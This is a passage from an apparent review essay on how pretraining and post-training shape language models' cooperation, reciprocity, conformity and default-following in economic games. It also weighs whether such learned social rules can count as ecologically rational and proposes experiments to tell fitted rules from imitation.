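The last column of the table is evidence in favour of post-training, because a useful rule for cooperating should respond to the cost of cooperation. When the cost of contributing tripled from 0.2 to 0.6 per unit, base models' contributions hardly changed, while post-trained models' contributions fell by about ten points. But the post-trained groups earned fewer points than the base groups in the public goods game and the donation game, since every contribution in these games adds to the group's total.

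### Giving every model the same record

When copies of a model play each other, changing the training stage changes the model, its partners and the history they produce together. Liu and colleagues therefore also gave different models identical records and asked each for a single decision. One test used scripted records, and its prompt said either that this was the last round, or that another would follow with 99% probability and the aim was to maximise long-run points. A reciprocating model that cooperates to protect future gains should cooperate less in the last round.

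In a game about sharing a limited resource, the prospect of further rounds raised restraint by 6 points in base models, 14 after supervised tuning and 25 after preference or reward training. Post-training therefore made cooperation in this game depend more on whether further rounds were expected. In the public goods game, the average contribution rate was 74% in the last round and 73% otherwise, even though contributing in a last round always loses points.

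The other test used the public goods game and real records from earlier play, which the prompt either showed or left out. It covered only the two post-trained stages. Seeing the record lowered contributions in all conditions:

| Training stage | Effect of the record when play may continue | Effect of the record in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | −16.3 points | −15.7 points |
| Preference or reward training | −22.0 points | −12.0 points |

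A player who wants only points should withhold in the last round whatever the record shows, so the models seem to have reacted to past behaviour even when it had no bearing on their points. The families differed widely, and hiding the record also shortened the prompt, which may explain part of the effect. The test included no base models, so the claim that post-training amplifies the curse still rests on the games in which each model's partners and history also changed.

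Later training can also raise cooperation. Liu and colleagues followed the Nemotron family through seven stages and found that a late round of reward training for following instructions increased cooperation with both short and long records, although cooperation still fell more from short to long records than in the base model. *The Memory Curse* tuned Mistral 7B on written reasoning from the public goods game, selected for its long-term outlook. With 80 visible rounds, the model's cooperation rose by 15 to 79 points across all four games. The researchers did not select for cooperative choices, but 98% of the selected reasoning ended in one, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

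### Cooperation before any tuning

Evidence from inside a model also suggests that the tendency to cooperate arises before post-training. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos applied the logit lens to the base version of Llama-3-8B. In a prisoner's dilemma, the probability of "Cooperate" passed 60% by layer 13 and peaked near 99% at layers 27 and 28. It didn't fall in the last layer, whereas it does in the tuned version. This suggests that tuning restrained a tendency the base model already had. It also fits the finding by Zhu and colleagues that base models conform more than their tuned versions.

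Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that the tendency comes from the mostly cooperative tone of human writing, but they present this as an interpretation, not a result. The comparison covers one pair of models and used early prompts that the researchers later replaced. The new prompts raised the tuned model's measured peak from about 80% to 95%, so the exact figures are unreliable. Because the tendency depends on the option names, it may be an association with a word more than a strategy.

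### Differences between developers

Affonso draws nearly the opposite conclusion from 25 post-trained models. They behaved similarly in coordination games and reasoned a similar number of steps ahead, which he attributes to the logic and mathematics in their shared pretraining text. But they differed greatly in how much they cooperated, and which company developed a model predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. He explains the differences in cooperation by each company's alignment training, the part of post-training that shapes a model's conduct.

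Models from different developers also reciprocate differently. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% after a defection, which is close to tit-for-tat. Gemini 3 Flash was less forgiving, at 83.6% and 0.3%. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in either case, and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%).

These figures show that development matters, but not which part of it. Companies also differ in their pretraining data, and none of the 25 models was a base model. Cooperation varied within companies too, from 1.5% to 53.7% at OpenAI, and from about 40% in Anthropic's small Haiku models to about 70% in its larger ones. When Affonso compared the wording of the models' reasoning, only Anthropic's models formed a recognisable group. He concedes that observational data can't identify the cause.

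### Where the findings conflict

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies made different comparisons. Itzhak and colleagues compared one instruction dataset with another, while Liu and colleagues compared models before and after tuning. Both results can be right, because if two datasets both make a model less cooperative, swapping them will change little even though tuning had a large effect.

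The studies also differ in what they measure. Training can move the cooperation rate, the response to a longer record and the probability of the word "Cooperate" inside a network in different directions, as it did in the late stage of the Nemotron family. Differences in option names make the results harder still to compare. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found constant cooperation when the options were named Cooperate and Defect, whereas Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters.

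The evidence conflicts on where cooperation comes from. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training instils it, while the base-model results suggest that much of it comes from pretraining and that post-training often reduces it. If so, Claude's high rate may mean that Anthropic's training preserved more of the original tendency. To decide between these explanations, researchers could give each of two base models two different kinds of post-training (cross-tuning) and measure how the four resulting models respond to cooperation and defection. For closed models such as Claude, only the developer could do this.

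### Copying choices that carry no information

If models do copy people, it matters whether they copy selectively. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) examined this in *Mimicry Without Understanding* by describing human choices in the prompt to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that the two had equal value.

In the first study, the prompt said that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which reveals that they liked Tenits. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. They took the sure amount more often when it was in the currency people liked. When taking it gave up no value, 37.5% of the simulated respondents followed the human preference. When the sure amount was only 5, half the value of the lottery, 17.0% still did.

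In the second study, people's choices no longer indicated which currency they valued more. The prompt said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone would who valued the currencies equally and wanted more money. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o's written answers always inferred that people preferred the currency they had chosen. This is a clear error, because a model that weighed others' choices as evidence would have treated the two prompts differently.

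In the third study, the prompt described a fictitious experiment in which people either avoided or sought gambles on a coin toss, then offered the models the same gambles. Yechiam and Tarabeih measured loss aversion, the weight on losses relative to equal gains, where 1 means equal weight. GPT-4o's average was 1.26 after it read about 10,583 cautious participants and 1.22 after it read about 43. When the participants had sought gambles, its average was 1.07 for both sample sizes. Qwen reacted more strongly to the human results and just as little to the sample size.

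Yechiam and Tarabeih see this indifference to sample size as shallow copying, but it is weaker evidence of that than the currency result. About 40% of the cautious group and about 80% of the other group accepted a gamble that risked $5 to win $6. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be chance even with 43 people, so a careful reader would also treat the two samples much alike. Adopting other people's taste for risk at all is odder than ignoring the sample size.

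The models did so even when the source called the taste a bias. In the last study, they made the same kind of choice after reading the abstract of one of three reviews of loss aversion in people. GPT-4o's average was 1.79 with a review that reported strong loss aversion, 1.04 with one that found almost none, and 1.09 with no review. Qwen's average rose only from 1.05 to 1.17. Yechiam and Tarabeih warn that papers about human biases could become self-fulfilling prophecies. But the prompt told the models to answer using only the information in the abstract, so they may have been following that instruction.

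Copying also depended on how the researchers presented the gambles. When GPT-4o considered all the gambles together instead of one at a time, it followed the human results only where doing so did not lower the expected value.

All four studies put the human behaviour in the prompt, whereas the copying account concerns behaviour in the training text. The results make it plausible that a model picks up human choices from text without checking what those choices reveal, but they don't show that this happens in pretraining. Both models had also been through post-training, which may have taught them to go along with whatever they read in a prompt.

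## What ecological rationality could mean for a system fitted to text

Yechiam and Tarabeih's models copied human preferences between two invented currencies even when those preferences revealed nothing. A sceptic could go further and argue that a language model's social rules can't be ecologically rational even when they work, because the model learned them in the wrong way. The argument runs as follows:

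1. A heuristic is ecologically rational only if it fits the environment where the agent uses it.
2. A rule can come to fit an environment only through success and failure there.
3. Training fits a language model to text, where success means predicting the next word, and not to the social situations in which an agent later acts.
4. So an agent's social rules are not ecologically rational, however sensible they look.

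Anyone who accepts the three premises has to accept the conclusion, so a defender must reject at least one of them.

### Testing the premises

Gigerenzer and Brighton would accept the premise about fit, since it follows from their definition of ecological rationality. They hold that every heuristic relies on some structure in the environment, so none is good or bad in itself. *Two types of ecological rationality* (Dekker and Remic, 2018) describes a rival meaning of the term in economics, but the sceptic follows Gigerenzer in using it for the strategies people use in real-world decisions.

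On this premise, two agents could read identical prompts and give identical answers, yet only one would be rational, because only one had competent peers. Philosophers call a theory externalist if it lets rationality depend on facts that the agent may have no way of knowing. In *Ecological rationality without externalism*, Thorstad (2026) says that most theories of ecological rationality are externalist, develops one that is not, and argues that it keeps many of their advantages. Such a theory might excuse an agent that had good reasons to trust peers that were in fact incompetent. But someone deciding whether to use the agent cares mainly about its results, and those depend on the peers it actually has.

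The premise about history is easier to attack. Gigerenzer and Brighton's conditions for each heuristic concern the present environment, not how anyone acquired the rule. In one of their examples, experienced retail managers treat a customer as inactive after nine months without a purchase. This rule predicted future purchases better than a statistical model that used more information. A new manager who read the rule in a handbook would predict just as well, with no history of success or failure. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where both worked, likewise describes ecological rationality as a match between mental strategies and "actual environments".

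The sceptic could reply that somebody must have had the history, even if the new manager didn't. That is plausible, and the same is true of some animals. To measure a possible nest, an ant lays a scent trail inside it, leaves, and later returns and judges the size by how often it crosses the old trail. The ant presumably didn't discover this rule by trial and error; evolution supplied it. But if a rule can fit because of what happened to an ant's ancestors or a manager's predecessors, a language model could also inherit one from the people who wrote its training text.

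A better reply is that a match without any history may be luck. That is a good reason to test a rule on many new cases before trusting it, but it doesn't make history part of what fit means. History doesn't guarantee fit in people either. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* shows that the process by which people supposedly adapt their heuristics would need astronomical computing resources to guarantee even minimal rationality. A sceptic who demands such a guarantee from language models would have to deny that people are ecologically rational too.

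The premise about training is partly out of date, because developers now also reward models for completing tasks, but it still describes pretraining correctly and points to a real difference between people and models. In *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024) describe next-word prediction as arguably a form of imitation, but suggest that models may only emulate, a distinction they take from the psychologist Michael Tomasello. A child who emulates an adult copies the adult's actions and their results without working out what the adult was trying to do, as true imitation requires. They suggest this could explain why GPT-3 needed over 200 billion tokens (words or word fragments) when an average 12-year-old has met about 100 million.

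If that is right, a model might learn that people join the longest queue without learning that they expect good food there. It would then have no basis for choosing differently when the queue is for something other than food. However, whether models grasp people's purposes is disputed, and text often states those purposes.

### Four environments

Even if a rule only has to match an environment in the present, we still have to specify which environment. Reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, faces a similar problem. One version asks whether the process is reliable under normal conditions. In *Reliabilist Epistemology Meets Bounded Rationality*, Dusi (2024) finds this insufficient and proposes judging reliability relative to the environment in which the reasoning takes place. For a language-model agent, there are at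 least four candidate environments, and each has different implications for conformity, default-following and reciprocity.

| Environment | What counts as success | Conformity fits if | Default-following fits if | Reciprocity fits if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | Predicting the next word | People in the text go along with the group | People in the text leave defaults alone | People in the text repay kindness and injury |
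| Human world that the text records | People reach their goals | Groups of people are usually right | Whoever sets defaults shares the chooser's aims | People meet the same partners again |
| Post-training | High ratings or rewards | Raters or answer keys favour the group's answer | Raters or task checks favour the preset option | Rewards count the points from later rounds |
| Setting of use | The user gets what they asked for | Peers are competent and make different mistakes | The default serves the user | The partner reacts and will be met again |

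Majority-following can fit the text corpus and fail in another of these environments. In Asch's experiments, participants gave the group's wrong answer on about a third of the critical trials. To predict a transcript of those trials as well as possible, a model should give the wrong line a probability of about one in three, however obvious the right one is. The same probability would be a serious fault in an agent that a user had asked to measure lines.

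Following others is often a good idea in the human world that the text records. Suppose five people answer a yes/no question independently and each is right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 84% of the time, so someone who is right only 75% of the time does better by adopting its answer. If enough people have learned this, their writing will show them following informed groups and ignoring uninformed ones, and a model could learn a useful rule from it. But the model may learn a distorted version, because people tend to write more about a lone dissenter who turned out to be right than about a group that was right as usual.

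Post-training could strengthen or weaken the rule, depending on the training examples. If a developer rewards correct answers on tasks where other agents' suggestions are usually right, the model should learn to follow them. If the suggestions are usually wrong, as in most conformity experiments, it should learn to resist them, and might then resist good advice too. Raters who like agreeable answers could teach a model to agree with the group whether or not the group is right.

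Training may also correct one case without changing the underlying habit. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (Suri, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a possible example involving a famous question about a woman named Linda. Most people judge that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. ChatGPT consistently made the same mistake until Suri wrote about it in a widely read post. The next day it answered correctly, perhaps because of further training on human feedback. The team then wrote a new question of the same form, about whether a woman reading in a café is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. ChatGPT made the mistake in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 10 of 20 people.

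When an agent is deployed, its peers may be copies of one model. If five copies always give the same answer and are right 70% of the time, their majority is also right only 70% of the time. An agent that is right 75% of the time should then keep its own answer. Following the majority helped it among people but makes it less accurate among copies, although the two prompts could be identical.

Defaults and reciprocity can go wrong in the same way. For instance, following a default can go wrong when an agent buys from a seller whose aims differ from the user's, and reciprocity can go wrong when the agent meets each partner only once.

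An agent should be judged in the setting where it is used, because that is where users gain or lose. The text corpus, the human world and post-training can explain why a rule does or doesn't fit that setting. Defenders of a behaviour don't show that it is rational by citing whichever environment makes it look best, and sceptics are wrong to assume that a rule fitted to the corpus can't fit any other environment.

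### Regularities that text preserves

The best evidence that text could pass on a fit to the human world comes from ecologically rational analysis, which Jagadish and colleagues developed. It combines two older approaches. In one, a researcher specifies a formal model of the environment and derives the best strategy from it. In the other, a researcher invents simple heuristics that suit real environments. To avoid specifying the environment or inventing heuristics by hand, Jagadish and colleagues had a language model write the environment.

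The researchers first asked the language model Claude 2 for pairs of quantities in which one predicts the other, such as calorie intake and weight. They then asked it for 20 examples of each, such as 2,300 calories and a weight of 152, which gave them about 10,000 small learning problems. Next they trained a separate neural network to predict the answers. After training, the network's weights stayed fixed, and it learned each new problem only from the examples it was given. They used the same method to build problems about sorting things into categories and choosing between two options.

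The invented problems had much the same structure as real ones. About 75% of the relationships were straight lines, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic, and most of the lines rose and started near zero. People find rising lines easiest to learn and tend to expect them. The network did too, with an average error of 0.53 on rising lines and 0.93 on falling ones. In an experiment on choosing between options with two attributes, the network was the best available explanation for an estimated 73% of participants. With four attributes, the figure was 63%. The network's lead was smaller in one of the category experiments, where it beat a rival model by only 43% to 41%.

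These results are evidence against the idea that a system fitted to text learns only about words. A language model can reproduce the typical shape of relationships between real quantities, and a network adapted to those shapes learns much as people do. The sceptic's premise about training should therefore be weakened to the claim that text is an indirect source of information about the world.

The results are little evidence of how a language model itself chooses, though, because the language model only wrote the problems. The network that behaved like people had learned by making predictions and being corrected, which is the kind of history the sceptic asks for. When Jagadish and colleagues used language models directly to predict people's behaviour, the language models did consistently worse than the network. None of the 15 experiments included a majority, a default or a partner who could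 cooperate, so nobody has shown that text preserves how often groups are right.

One finding looks especially relevant to heuristics but depends little on text. In earlier work, people who knew which attributes of two options mattered most relied on a single attribute, while people who knew only whether each attribute was good or bad weighted them equally. Jagadish's networks did the same. On a measure of how unevenly they weighted the attributes, where 0 means equally, they scored 0.34 when importance was known and 0.07 when only direction was known. But the researchers had told the language model to write problems with those structures, and a network trained on problems built by hand made the same switch. The finding shows that a flexible network can come to act like a simple heuristic when its environment rewards one, but it isn't evidence that the language model has learned which heuristic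 suits which environment.

A model can also have information without using it. In Akata and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 correctly predicted that its partner would alternate between two options but still kept choosing its own favourite. A model could likewise have learned how reliable different groups of people are and still follow them all equally.

### Whether less is more for a large model

People usually justify simple rules by saying that they save effort and overfit less. Either reason could make conformity or default-following rational in a language model, but only in some circumstances.

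Copying the majority saves a language model no effort in an immediate answer, because the model processes the whole prompt before it answers, and producing each word takes about the same amount of computation whether it relies on one cue or 20. Copying can save a lot when the alternative is to write out long reasoning, call a tool or pay for information, as in the basket game. An agent that accepts a colleague's answer instead of repeating an hour of work saves effort in the same way a person would.

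A model may also have inherited shortcuts without the limits that made them worthwhile. Jagadish and colleagues note that models' training data may already reflect human limits, because people with limited attention and memory produced it. A possible example is anchoring, the tendency to let an arbitrary number influence an estimate. Suri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, the model behind an early ChatGPT, to think of a random number and then estimate how many books a bartender in Memphis owns. The average estimate was 21 books when the random number was between 10 and 20, and 106 when it was between 100 and 200. The averages for people were 23 and 81.

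Psychologists usually attribute such effects to a wish to save effort or an aversion to losses. Suri and colleagues argue that a language model has neither, so patterns in language may be enough to produce the effects. They assumed, without testing, that the model lacks these processes. Letting an earlier number influence an estimate also has a sensible origin, because a number that someone mentions before asking for one is usually relevant in ordinary conversation. The same habit leads to errors when the number is random.

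In 20 studies that Gigerenzer and Brighton describe, a heuristic called take-the-best predicted more accurately than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs every cue. Take-the-best checks cues from most to least reliable and decides by the first one that distinguishes the options. It used 2.4 cues on average, while regression used 7.7. It also beat a neural network at every sample size in a task about city populations. Its advantage comes from low variance, meaning that its predictions depend little on chance features of a particular sample, so it overfits less.

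Fu and Sridharan apply this argument to large models, which they consider prone to overfitting in new situations because they have so many adjustable parameters. But variance also depends on how much data a method is fitted to. Gigerenzer and Brighton themselves say that a highly flexible mind works best with large samples in a fairly stable world, which describes pretraining quite well. The small network that lost to take-the-best had to learn about cities from scratch, whereas a large language model has already been trained on text about them. When such a model fails in a new setting, the more likely cause is that the setting differs from its training data, and more text of the same kind wouldn't help.

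Overfitting becomes a danger again when a model has to learn from the prompt, because a prompt may contain very few observations. Suppose three peers answer yes/no questions independently, and each is right 70% of the time. An agent that takes their majority answer is right 78% of the time. A more sophisticated agent estimates each peer's reliability from the last five rounds, adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure so that the estimate never reaches 0% or 100%. It then weights each peer's vote by the log-odds of that estimate, as in the Bayesian benchmark for majorities.

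| Correct answers in five rounds | Estimated reliability | Weight of the peer's vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 1.79 |
| 4 | 71% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 57% | 0.29 |
| 2 | 43% | −0.29 |

The three peers are equally good, so any difference between their records is luck. Yet the sophisticated agent gives a peer with a perfect record more weight than two peers with four and three correct answers combined, whose weights add up to 1.20. It even treats the answer of a peer with two correct answers as evidence for the opposite answer. Averaged over all possible records, the agent is right about 70% of the time, no more often than a single peer, and it would do better by ignoring the records.

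The simple rule's advantage depends on the environment. If one peer is right 95% of the time and the other two 55%, the majority is right 77% of the time, while an agent with a long enough record would learn to follow the expert and approach 95%. The advantage also depends on what the agent knows beforehand. The sophisticated agent overreacts because it starts with no idea how good peers usually are. One that expected most peers to be about equally competent would make much smaller adjustments after five rounds and do as well as the simple majority, or nearly so. A language model could have learned such expectations from text. If so, it needs a heuristic less than a statistical method that starts from nothing does. So "less is more" can justify following the majority when an agent has short records and poor expectations, but not when the prompt already says how reliable each peer is.

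### Rules in the model or only in its outputs

Another objection, separate from the question of fit, is that an agent acts as if it followed the majority but contains no such rule. On this view, "heuristic" is a researcher's summary of the outputs, so it makes no sense to ask whether the agent's heuristic is rational.

Gigerenzer and Brighton's own standards support this objection. They define heuristics as processes that ignore information, not as patterns of choice, and they want each one specified by how it searches, when it stops and how it decides. They criticize "as if" explanations, such as Richard Dawkins's claim that someone catching a ball behaves as if he had solved differential equations. Solving the equations would also lead to a catch, but experiments show that players rely on simpler rules. Once the ball is high in the air, a player can fix their gaze on it and adjust their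 running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. Gigerenzer and Brighton also quote Simon's remark that "a running program is the moment of truth". A language model is a running program, but nobody can read a search rule or a stopping rule from its weights.

The strongest reply is that a description of outputs is enough if it predicts outputs in new situations. Two processes that agree on familiar cases usually differ on others. A player who calculated where the ball would land could run straight there and wait, whereas one who keeps the angle of gaze constant arrives at the same time as the ball. Researchers can therefore compare rules by their predictions even when they can't see inside the agent. The internal process still matters for predicting where a rule will fail, but there is little evidence about it. Ni and Zou found that some models kept the intermediate step towards their own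 answer while giving the group's, which suggests that following the group was separate from forgetting the answer, but they didn't identify a majority rule.

Gigerenzer and Brighton set three requirements for a fair test, and all of them apply to models. Researchers should compare several candidate rules rather than test one against chance, check whether people switch rules as the environment changes, and analyse each individual separately, because an average can hide how individuals behave. In one experiment, people had to say which of two cities was larger when they recognised only one of them but knew that it lacked an international airport. On average they chose the recognised city 82% of the time, which the researchers took as evidence that they were weighing recognition against other knowledge. A reanalysis found that most people had chosen it almost every time, nine of them in all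 32 cases and eight in all but one.

A conformity rate averaged across models can mislead. An average of 50% could come from models that all follow the group half the time, or from some that always follow and others that never do. Even for a single model, a rate of 50% could mean that it follows the group on difficult questions and ignores it on easy ones, which would be a much better rule than following at random.

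### An observation that would separate fit from imitation

Blind copying can look like a rule suited to its environment until conditions change. Hillier and colleagues describe agents that learned to navigate by following an expert. The agents did well while the expert was present and failed once it was gone. The researchers got better results when, among other changes, they had the expert drop out during training and varied the surroundings, so that the agents had to learn the route and not just the expert's movements.

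Majority-following is most informative to study in settings where people's habits don't match the group's accuracy. To find these, a researcher would need to know, for many settings, how often people follow the majority and how often the majority is right. The two probably rise together in most settings, so a model that copied people would behave like one that tracked accuracy. But suppose that people follow a crowd of investors 80% of the time although the crowd is right only half the time, and follow a panel of weather forecasters 40% of the time although the panel is right 90% of the time. A model that follows the investors far more than the forecasters is imitating people, while one that does the opposite has a rule that fits the world better than the habits it read about. The researcher would have to choose settings where the model knows little about the question itself, since otherwise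 it could be following its own knowledge.

To test whether an agent can fit a rule to a new environment, and not only apply one it brings to the prompt, a researcher could divide its peers into two groups marked with arbitrary symbols. The agent then answers a series of yes/no questions and sees the correct answer after each. One group is right 90% of the time and the other 10%. Because the symbols mean nothing in human writing, the agent can't know in advance which group to trust. After enough rounds, it should follow the good group and do the opposite of what the bad one says, which would make it right 90% of the time with either. Halfway through, the researcher swaps the symbols without warning. An agent whose rule responds to success and failure should make some mistakes and then recover, while one that copies a familiar scene from its training text should keep agreeing with both groups,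 or keep distrusting the group that was bad at first.

An agent that passed this test would have acquired, within a single prompt, the history of success and failure that it lacked according to the argument. That would be so even if the model had learned how to learn from text, as it probably had. Failing the test would be just as informative. If an agent received clear feedback for 50 rounds and still followed the group that was nearly always wrong, its conformity would not be a good rule in that setting, even if it was a good rule in the human world behind its training text.
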